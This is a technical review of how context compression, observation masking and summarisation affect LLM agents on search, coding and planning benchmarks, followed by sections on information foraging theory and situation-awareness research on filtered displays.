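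| AgentIR | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 | 57.7 |
| AgentIR | Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 | 48.3 |

Zhang and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. With the weak retriever, BM25, masking adds about 6 points, because the agent finds too little relevant evidence for a cleaner context to help much. The gain peaks at 11.7 points when a strong retriever finds the evidence but the model struggles to separate it from everything else. Once a model answers more than about 70% of questions correctly with its full context, the gain shrinks to almost nothing or becomes a loss. They think such a model can already ignore irrelevant material, so masking mainly removes evidence it would have used.

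The regimes fit the overall trend better than the individual results. Qwen3.6-35B gained only 2.7 points with BM25, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 3.8 despite starting at 80.5%. Model size alone does not determine the gain. Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B have the same architecture and number of parameters and differ only in training, yet with AgentIR one gained 11.7 points and the other 3.7.

The counts of rescued and broken questions help to test the explanation for strong models. For Qwen3.5-35B with AgentIR, rescued questions outnumbered broken ones by about 3 to 1. For GPT-OSS-120B the ratio was about 1 to 1. A ratio of 3 to 1 and a net gain of 11.7 points imply that masking rescued about 17.6% of all questions and broke about 5.9%. That is 47% of the earlier failures (r = 0.473) and 9% of the earlier successes (b = 0.093). If masking affected an agent with GPT-OSS-120B's starting accuracy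 at exactly the same rates, the change would be

Δ = 0.206 × 0.473 − 0.794 × 0.093 ≈ 0.024

The gain would fall from 11.7 points to 2.4 simply because the agent has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to break. This can explain most of the decline at the strong end of the curve without assuming that the model filters better. It can't explain the low gains with BM25, because an agent that fails three-quarters of the questions still has many failures to rescue. The shortage of evidence is a convincing explanation for those low gains.

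Results on the live web are harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 72.8% to 68.0% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and rose from 70.0% to 78.0% on xBench-DeepSearch, a test of web research. Zhang and colleagues attribute the opposite results to different starting accuracies, but 72.8% and 70.0% are too close to support that. The changes amount to five of GAIA's 103 questions and eight of xBench's 100, so either could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model on all three live-web tests, gained at most one point on any of them.

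Masking also made agents use more tool calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, it added 20 to 92 calls per question, and GPT-OSS-120B made 69 extra calls and scored 0.1 points higher. Zhang and colleagues describe this as trading tokens for turns, since the agent takes more steps but uses less text in each. When the trade succeeded, the whole run often used fewer tokens than it did without masking. Most of the increase in tokens came from questions that the agent failed because of masking, where it searched again for pages it had already read.

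### Attention and reopened pages

To find out why removing old observations usually does little harm, Zhang and colleagues measured attention in 150 unmasked runs for each of three combinations of model and retriever. At the start of each reasoning step, the model's own earlier reasoning received 53.7% of its attention and past observations received 25.6%, although observations filled more than 85% of the context. The most recent observations received about 10%, the ones just before them 1.7%, and older ones near 0.7%. Attention to reasoning rose again, to about 4%, for the oldest turns, in which the agent broke the question into parts and made its plan.

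Similarly, the agents mostly reopened either the page they had just retrieved or the first page of the run. Masking strengthened this tendency. A five-turn window therefore mainly removes text that the agent was unlikely to look at again.

However, low attention does not prove that an observation is useless. The experiments by Gao and colleagues suggested that a model can use a passage that gets only a small share of its attention. Zhang and colleagues also averaged attention over many parts of the model, which can hide a few components that retrieve the right passage. They measured attention at the first token of a reasoning step, before the model had written the thought that might lead it to reread an old page. All three combinations gained from masking, so the measurements do not cover the strong models that masking did not help or made worse.

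The design keeps old error messages and exact web addresses visible, and both choices reduced failed attempts to open a page. In tests on 100 questions, the failure rate with both kept was 18.6% for Qwen3.5-4B and 20.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. Masking the error messages along with everything else raised the rates to 22.6% and 24.6%, since an agent that cannot see its earlier mistake may repeat it. Replacing the addresses with page titles raised them to 20.8% and 26.2%. These tests changed one feature at a time and measured tool errors rather than correct answers, but they suggest that a few short items can be worth keeping when the harness removes the long text around them.

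Two questions show how masking can cause or prevent a wrong answer. The first asked when a celebrity couple's relationship had ended. An interview gave the date as June 2023, while a news article reported the announcement in August. With its full context, GPT-OSS-120B answered June. The masked agent also found the June date early on, but placeholders later replaced those search results. By the end, the only evidence it could see was the August article, and it answered August. The model stated 97% confidence in both runs, so an overseer could not have spotted the error from the confidence figure.

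This looks like a simple omission error, but the agent had repeated the June date in its reasoning at turn 3. The masking rule preserves reasoning, so that note should still have been in the context when the agent answered. The agent may have lost the evidence for the date and then given too little weight to its own note.

The second question asked for a guitarist who founded a band in the 1970s and died in 2003. With its full context, the agent settled on a Moroccan band that fitted some of the clues, and after 24 rounds it gave a wrong name. With masking, the agent also spent many rounds on wrong bands, but it kept changing direction and reached the right one after more than 30. One pair of runs cannot show that masking made the difference, but the case fits the idea that a long record of a wrong lead can keep an agent pursuing it.

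### Equal scores from different tasks

Satish and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison, with nearly 35,000 runs of Mini-SWE-Agent. They used three open models, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 40 from Terminal-Bench, whose tasks involve command-line work such as setting up software or processing data. They ran each combination of task, model and policy three times. In the main comparison, policies with an adjustable depth removed half of the compressible history at each cut. These are the SWE-bench success rates for six of the policies:

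| Policy | Qwen3.5-35B | Devstral-Small-2-24B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 53.0% | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| Truncation | 44.3% | 55.7% | 38.3% |
| Clearing old tool outputs at a threshold | 53.7% | 53.0% | 38.7% |
| Clearing old tool outputs at every step | 51.3% | 38.7% | 41.3% |
| Full summary | 42.0% | 52.7% | 28.3% |
| Clearing, then full summary | 52.0% | 54.3% | 36.3% |

For Qwen, clearing tool outputs at a threshold matched full context while using 57% of the tokens. A full summary used 59% but lost 11 points. Since token use was so similar, the loss must come from what the summary removed or changed. The ranking did not carry over to other models. Devstral lost only 3 points with full summaries but 17 with clearing at every step. Clearing at every step hardly affected the other two models. Satish and colleagues could not determine the cause of these reversals.

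Two choices helped all three models on SWE-bench when the policy used a summary with fixed headings. Keeping recent turns word for word, instead of summarising everything, added 7 to 9 points. Clearing old tool outputs before writing the summary added 8 to 10 points. Either the long outputs had distracted the summariser, or clearing them had often freed enough room to delay the summary.

To see which tasks changed, Satish and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least two of its three runs succeeded. With clearing followed by a full summary, Qwen solved 52 tasks, one fewer than the 53 it solved with full context. But 15 results changed, because Qwen solved seven tasks that it had failed with full context and failed eight that it had solved. With truncation, it gained three tasks and lost 14. Across the policies, Qwen gained between two and seven of the 47 tasks it had failed with full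 context, and lost between six and 14 of the 53 it had solved.

Some of this turnover must be chance, since requiring two successes out of three reduces random variation but does not remove it. A second set of full-context runs would show how much is chance. Even so, a company that changes its compression policy because the average score stays the same may find that the agent now fails at jobs its users relied on.

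Losses were larger on Terminal-Bench, where 11 of the 12 policies lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Satish and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the tasks themselves. An agent that repairs software can recover much of what it has done from the code and its patches, whereas command-line tasks may depend more on earlier output. But the policies also cut the context far more often on Terminal-Bench. The researchers had based each threshold on the length of the uncompressed runs, so Qwen's was 15,000 tokens on SWE-bench and only 3,000 on Terminal-Bench. On tasks solved both with and without compression, truncation occurred about nine times per run on Terminal-Bench and fewer than twice on SWE-bench.

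A separate test on 25 SWE-bench tasks suggests that frequent cuts hurt performance. When the threshold for full summaries rose from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, the average number of cuts fell from 4.85 to 1.15 per run, and Qwen's success rate rose from 50.7% to 62.7%. Commercial agents usually compact at much higher thresholds, so the losses on Terminal-Bench are probably larger than their users would see after a single compaction.

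### Work that completion rates conceal

A success rate can also stay the same because the agent does extra work to make up for lost information. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen used about a third as many tokens under some policies but took 20% to 80% longer. The agent made more calls, and where a policy used summaries, writing them took 28% to 46% of the time in solved runs. Using fewer tokens did not always lower the bill either, because providers charge much less for text they processed in an earlier call, and rewriting the history makes the model process the changed text again.

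In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Liu (2026) separated this extra work from the task itself. In a simulated planning problem, an agent had 24 turns to complete ten interdependent jobs that shared scarce resources. Some tool calls looked up information, and others carried out a job. Before each turn, the harness deleted the older history, keeping about a fifth of the total. The agent could make several calls per turn, so it could look up much more without running out of turns.

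GPT-5.5 completed 80% of the jobs with its full history and 85% with the shortened one, a difference that could easily be chance. But its look-ups rose from 21.0 to 63.9 per run, while the number of calls that carried out jobs stayed about the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's look-ups rose from 22.2 to 55.1, and its completion rate fell from 83% to 72%. Qwen3.7-Plus made only about three more look-ups, and its completion rate fell from 75% to 66%. With ten runs per condition, neither drop in completion rate is statistically significant, but the increase in look-ups is significant for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek.

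Liu then put parts of the deleted information back into DeepSeek's context. Restoring facts that the agent could have looked up, such as which job had to come first, lowered total tool calls from 72.9 to 35.8 and raised completion from 66% to 80%. Restoring facts that existed only in the agent's own history, such as why an earlier attempt had failed, left tool calls almost unchanged at 69.0 but raised completion to 78%. An agent that loses information mainly does extra work if it can look the information up, and otherwise has to proceed without it.

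A better summary avoided most of the extra work. A program that kept the observed facts and dropped the agent's reasoning produced a history the same size as simple deletion did. With this history, DeepSeek completed 83% of the jobs with 19.5 look-ups, compared with 19.0 when it had its full history. The program suited this environment, so a general summariser may not do as well. In another test, Liu took the retained facts that the agent could have looked up and replaced them with invented ones about nonexistent jobs and resources. Look-ups rose by 57%, but the completion rate did not change significantly. Someone who checked only the completion rate would have missed that the agent was working from a false record.

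The same deletion did not increase look-ups in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent can look around again. But the agent completed only 10% of those tasks even with its full history, so this is a weak test of how deletion affects agents that are making progress.

### Do better models need less filtering?

Zhang and colleagues expect that capable models may learn to ignore old material, which would make filtering unnecessary. Their experiments and those of Satish and colleagues don't show whether this is true of frontier models, because both teams tested only open models. Lindenbauer and colleagues included Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it dates from 2025, and their results were mixed. With full history, thinking raised the success rates of both Gemini and Qwen3-32B. Masking helped Gemini without thinking but hurt it with thinking, while the reverse was true for Qwen.

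Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including software repair, command-line work and customer service. They limited the context to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. When the context reached a threshold, the model summarised its progress and continued in a new conversation containing only the task and the summary. Compared with keeping the full history, Claude's results ranged from 3.7 points worse to 5.6 points better, and GPT's from 3.3 worse to 4.4 better. Each model lost more than two points in at most five of the 22 settings.

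The looser settings are a mild test. With its full history, the median GPT-5.6 Sol run reached only 18,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified, so most runs would not have reached the highest threshold of 36,000. A harder test made the models compact after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude went from 70.0% to 70.2% and GPT from 84.4% to 82.4%. On a newer version of Terminal-Bench, Claude rose from 47.2% to 51.8% and GPT fell from 87.6% to 84.3%, a loss of three tasks out of 89. These changes are small compared with most of the losses that Satish and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench with Qwen, although the tasks and summarising methods also differed.

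So on long tasks, removing their history seems to neither help nor hurt frontier models much. But filtering the input can still help them a lot. When Belcak and colleagues left long documents in files and let the model search them with ordinary commands, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1.0 and 30.9 points higher than when it received the whole text, even though its context window holds about a million tokens. Two likely reasons are that the model had less to distract it and that commands can find and count items exactly, while a model reading the text does so less reliably.

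*LOCA-bench* (2026) also found that stronger models can benefit more from managing their context. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 gained much more from a memory tool, which lets an agent keep notes outside its context, than from methods that mainly delete text. The same tool made the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 worse. Better models may therefore be less reliant on a harness that deletes old text and more able to use tools for storing and finding it.

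Omission remains a problem when an agent cannot recover the omitted information. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had one of twelve recent models compact the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the same point, but it could take no more actions than the successful run had needed. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% when the best of the twelve models, Claude Opus 5, compacted the history.

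This test is much harsher than ordinary use. The software histories averaged only 8,800 tokens, and few products would compact a history that short. Compaction probably did not cause the entire fall from 100%, because even an agent with its full history might need more actions than the earlier run took. Unlike the agents in this test, Belcak and colleagues' agents could repeat a search or reread a file after a poor summary. Frontier models may appear to tolerate compaction largely because they can recover in this way.

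The timing of compaction also mattered. In web research, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through the task to 34.6% when it came at three-quarters, because the evidence the agent had gathered existed only in its context. In software repair, later compaction raised success from 64.0% to 86.1%, because more of the work was already in the code. An agent that continued from the partly repaired code with neither history nor summary succeeded 66.7% of the time at the quarter mark, so the summary added nothing there. At three-quarters, it succeeded 71.9% of the time, so the summary added 14 percentage points.

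Chen and colleagues also examined how the failed runs went wrong. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries presented an unconfirmed idea as settled in 56.7% of the runs that stopped early with a wrong result, compared with 46.0% of the runs that ran out of actions. An overseer can spot repeated work in the trace, but a run that stops early on a false conclusion may look like a finished task.

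## Information foraging: how cues guide what an agent looks at

Agents that cope well with a shortened history often do so by looking things up again. But an agent must choose which file, page or log to open before reading it, so it relies on cues such as names, titles and links. Information foraging theory explains how people make such choices. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed it in the 1990s from biologists' mathematical models of how animals look for food. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999), the standard statement of the theory, covers how long to stay with a source, which kinds of source to use, and how to judge a source from its cues.

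*Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) compares a wolf, which hunts for prey, with a spider, which builds a web and lets prey come to it. Searching for information is like hunting, and filtering it is like building a web. An agent with a curated context depends on both, because a filter determines what reaches the agent and it has to search for the rest.

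### The rate of gain

A patch is a place where related information lies close together, such as a log, a website or a page of search results. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, sets out the central formula of the 1999 paper:

R = G / (T_B + T_W)

G is the value of the information gained, T_B is the time spent between patches, and T_W is the time spent within them. The theory assumes that a searcher tries to maximize R, the rate of gain, over the long run.

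Suppose an agent takes ten seconds to find a log. The raw log yields four useful facts in 30 seconds of reading, so R = 4/(10 + 30) = 0.10 facts per second. A filtered version yields three of those facts in ten seconds of reading, so R = 3/(10 + 10) = 0.15. The filtered log is better by this measure, even if the agent needs the missing fact to reach the right answer.

The biologist Eric Charnov proposed that a searcher should leave a patch when its current yield falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. Suppose a program sorts the raw log so that the most relevant lines come first. The agent then finds two facts in the first five seconds, a third after ten seconds and a fourth after 30. If it stops after five seconds, its average rate, counting ten seconds of travel, is 2/15, or about 0.13 facts per second. The third fact takes five more seconds, a rate of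 0.20, so waiting for it raises the average to 0.15. The fourth takes another 20 seconds, a rate of only 0.05, so the agent should leave without it.

If finding the next log took two seconds instead of ten, the agent should leave the current one even earlier. Leaving after five seconds would give it two facts every seven seconds, or about 0.29 per second, compared with 0.20 if it waited for the third fact. A searcher who can move between sources quickly should therefore read less of each one. This matters for agents because a command can find the next file almost instantly.

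In this example, sorting gives the same rate as filtering, 0.15, but the agent can still reach the fourth fact. Pirolli and Card recommended sorting for Scatter/Gather, a program for browsing large document collections that mixed relevant and irrelevant titles at random. Their model predicted that putting the relevant titles first would raise the rate of gain and shorten the time people spent on each group of documents. Unlike titles, log lines record events in order, and sorting them loses that order unless every line keeps its timestamp.

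### What the rate leaves out

In ten minutes, an agent with filtered logs could read 30 of them and collect three facts from each, for a total of 90. An agent with raw logs could read only 15 but collect four facts from each, for a total of 60. If the fourth fact settles each diagnosis, only the agent with raw logs has settled any, despite collecting fewer facts overall.

The fault lies partly in counting facts as if they were equally valuable. Pirolli and Card counted relevant documents in their own experiments, but they also argued that information has value only in relation to a task. According to Bryant, Pirolli later defined the value of information as the improvement it makes to the outcome. If a price-comparison site helps a shopper find the same product at a lower price, the information is worth the difference in price minus the cost of finding it.

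Under the theory, the raw log can be the better choice if facts are weighted by value instead of counted. If the fourth fact is worth w ordinary facts, the raw log has the higher rate when (3 + w)/40 > 3/20, that is, when w > 3. But the designer of a filter has to estimate w before anyone knows what went wrong. Adding up values also misrepresents facts that are useful only together, such as the time of a settings change and the time of the first failure.

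A high long-run rate also matters only if the searcher has other uses for the time it saves, as a support agent with hundreds of tickets waiting does. An agent investigating one serious incident may have nothing else to do, and it should keep reading if the fourth fact is worth 20 more seconds.

### Which sources to include

The diet model, named by analogy with an animal's choice of food, covers which kinds of item a searcher should bother with. Each kind i has an average value g_i, a processing time t_i and an encounter rate λ_i, which is how many such items turn up per unit of search time. A searcher who uses a given set of kinds can expect the rate

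R = Σ λ_i g_i / (1 + Σ λ_i t_i)

To find the best set, the searcher ranks the kinds by profitability, g_i/t_i, and starts with the most profitable. The searcher adds the next kind only if its profitability is at least the rate already achievable without it.

Bryant repeats an example of Pirolli's about a woman who takes orders by email. Each order earns her $10, one junk message in 100 saves her $10, and each message takes a minute to read. Reading junk mail is therefore worth 10 cents a minute on average. If she gets one order every 240 minutes, reading only orders earns her about 4 cents a minute (10/241 dollars), so she should read the junk mail as well. If she gets one every hour, reading only orders earns her about 16 cents a minute, so she should ignore the junk mail. The amount of junk mail makes no difference to either decision.

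For an agent that reads logs, routine INFO messages are like the junk mail. The average one is worth almost nothing, so under the diet rule an agent with plenty of error messages to read should skip them all. It would then miss the rare INFO message that records a cause, such as the cut in database connections at the online shop. The rule is based on the average value of each kind of item, so it works badly when nearly all the value lies in a few items that look like the rest.

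### Following scent through source code

Information scent is how strongly cues such as titles, file names and links suggest that a source is worth opening. According to *Information Farming* (2026), people are more likely to invest effort in a source with a strong scent and may give up on one with a weak scent. Small differences in scent compound along a chain of links. An agent that picks the right link 90% of the time will get through four links in a row 66% of the time (0.9⁴), compared with 24% for an agent that picks correctly 70% of the time.

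Debugging is a useful test of the theory because programmers have to find a few relevant lines in a large body of code. *How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, 2013) studied ten professional programmers at IBM. Each spent up to an hour on each of two real problems in RSSOwl, a news reader they had not worked on before, with about 80,000 lines of code. One problem was a broken feature and the other a missing one. The programmers thought aloud, and the researchers classified what they said.

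On average, the programmers spoke about scent 4.14 times as often as about hypotheses, meaning explicit ideas about where the bug was or how to fix it. Every programmer spoke about scent more often than hypotheses on both problems. They often set out to find one thing but followed a more promising cue they came across.

This ratio probably overstates the role of scent. Lawrance and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to talk about what they see on the screen than about their hypotheses. They also counted only explicit remarks as hypotheses, so someone who opened a file because of an unspoken hypothesis would have added to the count for scent. The study shows that programmers follow cues constantly, but not that they do so without a hypothesis.

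The researchers also tested whether a program could predict where the programmers would go. Their model, PFIS (Programmer Flow by Information Scent), starts with a map of every link that a programmer can follow with one click, such as the link from the use of a function to its definition. It scores each link by how closely the words around it match the bug report, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then spreads simulated programmers through the code, step by step:

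A(t) = α · PS · A(t − 1) + E

A(t) describes how the simulated programmers are spread over the code after t steps. PS contains the probability of following each link, E marks the starting place, and α allows for programmers who stop following links.

On the broken feature, PFIS ranked the places programmers visited next about 22 positions higher, on average, than a simpler model did by comparing the bug report with the text of each possible destination. On the missing feature, the simpler model did better by about 15 positions. The paper's conclusion that PFIS predicts navigation more accurately therefore holds for only one of the two problems. Even there, scent usually only narrows down where a programmer will look next, because a list of predictions long enough to include the right place about 90% of the time would also include about 20% of the wrong ones.

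Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues (2008), in *Using Information Scent to Model the Dynamic Foraging Behavior of Programmers*, found that PFIS predicted a programmer's navigation significantly better than the choices of other individual programmers did, and almost as well as the combined choices of a group.

People's goals also affect what they look for. In *To fix or to learn?*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2015) split 11 participants into two groups, asking one to fix a bug and the other to learn enough to help someone else fix it. The groups used different kinds of patch, sought different information and succeeded with different tactics. The study was small, but it gives reason to doubt that one filtered view can serve both an agent repairing a program and a person who has to understand the repair.

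### When a filter removes the trail

Lawrance and colleagues describe a case in which cues fail. If the code inside a class (a unit of a program) matches the bug report but the links to the class do not, PFIS will not predict a visit there. The simpler model will, because it compares the bug report with the code itself. Similarly, an agent can find a badly labelled file by searching its text, but only if it knows which words to search for.

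A filter can create the same problem by deleting the cues that lead to a source. Suppose the raw log in the earlier example also contains the line "settings loaded from pool.conf". The filter drops this line because it reports nothing unusual. But the line names a file that the agent could open in two seconds and read for eight seconds to gain four more facts. With the raw log, the agent would then collect eight facts in 50 seconds, or 0.16 facts per second, compared with 0.15 for the filtered log. A designer who measured only what the agent gained from the log itself would have chosen the filter.

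Such an omission is hard to detect from the agent's permissions or storage, because the file still exists and the agent is allowed to open it. But nothing in the context gives it a reason to. Short identifiers such as file paths, request numbers and web addresses can be worth keeping in the context even when they have no value as evidence. For example, the search agents that Zhang and colleagues tested more often failed to open pages when placeholders kept the titles but not the exact addresses.

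### Agents that fetch material on demand

Some agents keep only pointers in their context, such as file paths, links or saved queries, and fetch the material when they need it. This limits distraction, but the agent can use a pointer well only if the pointer indicates roughly what the material contains.

*PatchScout* (West and Dragut, 2026) describes a web-collection system built around this kind of choice. The system tries to gather as many pages as possible on a theme, such as US colleges with autism support programmes. One agent writes search queries, a second ranks the links it finds and decides when to leave, and a third judges whether each visited page is relevant. All three use DeepSeek-V3.1.

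A patch consists of the search results for one query and the pages within a few clicks of them. This is usually too much to read in full. With ten results, eight links per page and a depth of three clicks, a patch can contain 10 × (8⁴ − 1)/(8 − 1) = 5,850 pages. The system therefore needs a rule for when to leave a patch. The rule can use the share of pages visited so far that were relevant (the patch's yield), or the average estimated probability that the ten most promising unopened links lead to relevant pages.

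West and Dragut gave each version of the system 10,000 page visits. In this table, "relevant" is the share of visited pages that were relevant, and "found" is the share of known universities or programmes that the system reached:

| When the system leaves a patch | Universities: relevant | Universities: found | Autism programmes: relevant | Autism programmes: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never starts a new search | 18.7% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
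| After 50 pages | 62.3% | 16.1% | 4.1% | 30.8% |
| Yield falls below a fixed threshold | 52.6% | 14.8% | 6.1% | 39.1% |
| Yield falls below the average of earlier patches | 73.1% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 31.6% |
| Expected yield falls below that average | 77.7% | 20.3% | 4.8% | 33.1% |

The fourth row shows that a high rate of gain can still produce a poor collection. While collecting university pages, the system visited 2,457 pages in a single patch centred on the University of Chicago. Of these, 2,399 were relevant, but they came from only 28 domains. An agent that reads hundreds of error messages about one failing service can make the same mistake, since each message is relevant but adds almost nothing new.

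Looking ahead worked much better for universities, but not for autism programmes. Most patches for autism programmes contained nothing useful, so the average yield fell almost to zero. Comparing each patch with the average then no longer made the system leave bad patches, but the fixed threshold still did. West and Dragut had chosen that threshold separately for each topic, which may have given it an advantage. Still, an agent searching many logs for the one line that shows the cause is in a similar position, because nearly every place it looks will contain nothing useful.

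Much of the improvement came from leaving patches at all, as the rule of 50 pages per patch shows. But the cues on links mattered too. Under the leaving rule that gave the highest share of relevant pages on the universities topic, that share fell from 86.2% to 53.5% when the system chose links at random instead of ranking them.

Foraging was unnecessary on one topic, because a single directory lists all 197 accredited US law schools. The commercial research agents Gemini Deep Research and Claude Deep Research found 93.4% and 91.9% of them, compared with 86.8% for the best version of PatchScout. PatchScout also reached the directory, but it had to choose between the directory's links and all the others it had collected. On the other three topics, PatchScout found between 1.6 and 11 times as many targets as the best research agent, although those agents stop once they have written a report.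 The law school result suggests that a complete, well-labelled index can help more than a clever search rule, and a harness could keep such an index of the material it removes.

### Foraging as a training reward

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, used the theory to train a small model with three billion parameters to search. In their method, InForage, the model receives a reward after each attempt at a question:

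reward = β^max(0, T − 2) × (outcome + α × gain)

The outcome is the score for the final answer. The gain is the largest share of the necessary documents that the model has retrieved, so a good search receives some reward even if the answer is wrong. T is the number of steps, and β is a number below 1 that reduces the reward for longer searches. With β = 0.9, for example, the reward for a correct answer after six steps would be 66% of the reward for the same result after two.

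InForage averaged 41.0% on eight sets of questions, compared with 35.6% for the best alternative. Part of that gain came from extra training data that Qian and Liu collected. Removing the reward for retrieving useful documents consistently lowered the scores, which is better evidence for the foraging idea than the overall gain.

Removing the penalty for long searches also lowered scores, except on Qian and Liu's own questions, which require at least four pieces of information from the web. Qian and Liu conclude that complex tasks may need longer searches. A penalty that teaches a model to stop promptly on easy questions could therefore cause omission errors on hard ones, where the evidence is scattered.

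*RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a web agent that uses words in the user's instructions to estimate whether a plain search or a full browser would do better, weighing the chance of success against the time each would take. It also records dead ends and penalizes returning to them. This saves effort when a page is useless, but it could keep the agent away from a page that becomes relevant once it knows what to look for.

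### Do models have foraging costs?

A person who opens the wrong file loses time and patience, but a model can read a page in seconds without tiring, and a harness can send several sub-agents to different sources at once. A theory based on human effort might therefore seem to have little to offer the designers of agents.

But the theory does not depend on fatigue. According to Bryant, it usually leaves out physical effort and uses time as a proxy for mental effort. The formula also works with tokens, money or page visits in place of seconds, as long as the supply is limited. The choice of unit affects the advice, because a search command may take little time but return thousands of tokens. An agent should therefore search more sparingly when it counts tokens than when it counts seconds.

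A more important difference is that a source continues to take up an agent's context after the agent has finished with it. A person spends no more time on a patch after leaving it, but if an agent opens a 6,000-token file at step 5 of a 50-step run, the file stays in the context for the remaining 45 steps unless the harness removes it. That adds 270,000 input tokens over the run, though usually at a reduced price. The file may also make the model's later reasoning less accurate, as the experiments on length and distractors showed. T_W includes neither of these effects. Masking reduces both, so an agent with a masked history has less reason to limit how many sources it opens.

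The objection is stronger when the theory is used to predict what agents will do. Pirolli and Card expected people's search habits to be reasonably efficient because people adapt to their surroundings. A model's habits come from its training, which may have rewarded correct answers regardless of how much searching they took. In PatchScout, InForage and SuperBrowser, the designers built the foraging rules into the software or the reward. The PatchScout and InForage results show that such rules can help, but not that an ordinary agent follows them. An overseer therefore cannot assume that an agent stopped searching because the remaining sources contained little useful information.

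## Situation awareness: what people miss when displays are filtered

Unlike the searchers in foraging theory, who decide what to open, pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators usually have the information in front of them already. Their difficulty is keeping up with it as it changes. Psychologists call an operator's grasp of what is going on situation awareness, and they have tested what happens to it when a display curates information for people by hiding, dimming or highlighting some of it.

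### Perception, comprehension and projection

Mica Endsley, the engineer who developed the standard account of situation awareness, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A failure at one level usually leads to failures at the levels above it.

Suppose an engineer is on call at the online shop when someone cuts the limit on database connections from 200 to 20. She fails at perception if her dashboard shows only errors and omits the change. She fails at comprehension if she sees the change but thinks it applies to a test system. She fails at projection if she understands that the live service is now limited to 20 connections but expects traffic to stay light, and so does not foresee the timeouts five minutes later. She does nothing in all three cases, but a fuller dashboard would help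 only in the first.

To measure awareness, Endsley devised a method in which the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as how high an aircraft is or which two aircraft will soon come too close. The experimenter can then check the answers against the simulator's record. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, used a similar method to question 20 air traffic controllers twice during re-created control errors.

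Because the screens are blank, the questions also test memory. A controller who has forgotten an aircraft's altitude but knows where to find it gets the same mark as one who never noticed the aircraft. This would be a serious flaw in a test of an agent that keeps file paths in its context and opens the files when it needs them.

### Data that were missing and data that nobody noticed

Jones and Endsley used the three levels to classify real errors in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996). They examined 143 incidents from a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for pilots and controllers, and found 262 errors of awareness:

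| Kind of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Perception: the data were not available | 13.0% |
| Perception: the data were hard to detect or tell apart | 11.1% |
| Perception: the data were available, but the person did not observe them | 35.1% |
| Perception: the person misread the data | 8.7% |
| Perception: the person forgot the data | 8.4% |
| Comprehension | 20.3% |
| Projection | 3.4% |

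About 76% of the errors were errors of perception. Data were missing in only 13% of the errors, while people overlooked available data in 35%. Adding information to the cockpit could have prevented some of the errors from missing data, but it might also have led people to overlook more, since every new item takes attention from the others.

However, the figure for missing data is probably too low, because the people involved wrote the reports and could mention missing information only if they later learned that it existed.

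The balance between types of error is different in medicine. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) found errors of awareness in 163 of the 200 incidents. Of these, 47% were errors of perception, 39% of comprehension and 15% of projection. In one case, an anaesthetist took over a patient after what he called a detailed handover, then connected a new infusion bag, which flushed concentrated adrenaline out of the tubing and into the patient. Either nobody had mentioned the adrenaline or he had forgotten it. In another case, intensive care staff had all the readings from an unfamiliar type of syringe pump but misunderstood how it worked, and the patient received a large unintended dose. Changing what the pump displayed might not have prevented this.

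When a case contained related errors at several levels, Schulz and colleagues counted only the most basic one. Perception is the most basic level, so errors of comprehension must have been even more common than the percentages suggest.

### Removing, dimming and highlighting

A designer who wants to reduce clutter can delete the less important items, make them fainter or draw attention to the important ones. Yeh and Wickens compared ways of doing this on electronic battlefield maps in *Attentional Filtering in the Design of Electronic Map Displays* (2001). They distinguished five classes of information by colour or brightness, or removed whole classes. Removal clears the most space, but a user who later needs a hidden class has to bring it back, which takes time and requires knowing that the class matters.

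Dimming avoids that difficulty. *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) tested it with 27 experienced US Navy users in a simulated air defence task. A program continuously rated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Users responded to threatening aircraft 25% more promptly than with an ordinary display, and the benefit was largest for threats towards the edges. Dimming barely affected which aircraft they judged to be threats. Users distrusted the program's ratings and spot-checked them, but 25 of the 27 preferred the dimmed display.

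The spot checks may explain why the users gained speed without losing accuracy. A dimmed aircraft stays in place on the screen, so users can check it at a glance and still see it turn suddenly towards the ship, which they could not do if it had been deleted. The reported comparison is with an undimmed display, so the experiment does not measure how much worse deletion would have been. The users were also experts at the task, and novices might have checked less.

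*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a smaller study of a military map on which software identifies possible targets with varying certainty. One version printed the probabilities beside each target. Another showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the probabilities. The researchers paused the scenario at decision points to test users' awareness, which was highest with the printed labels. The result is tentative because few people took part, but it suggests that requiring even a trivial action to see information can keep people from looking at it.

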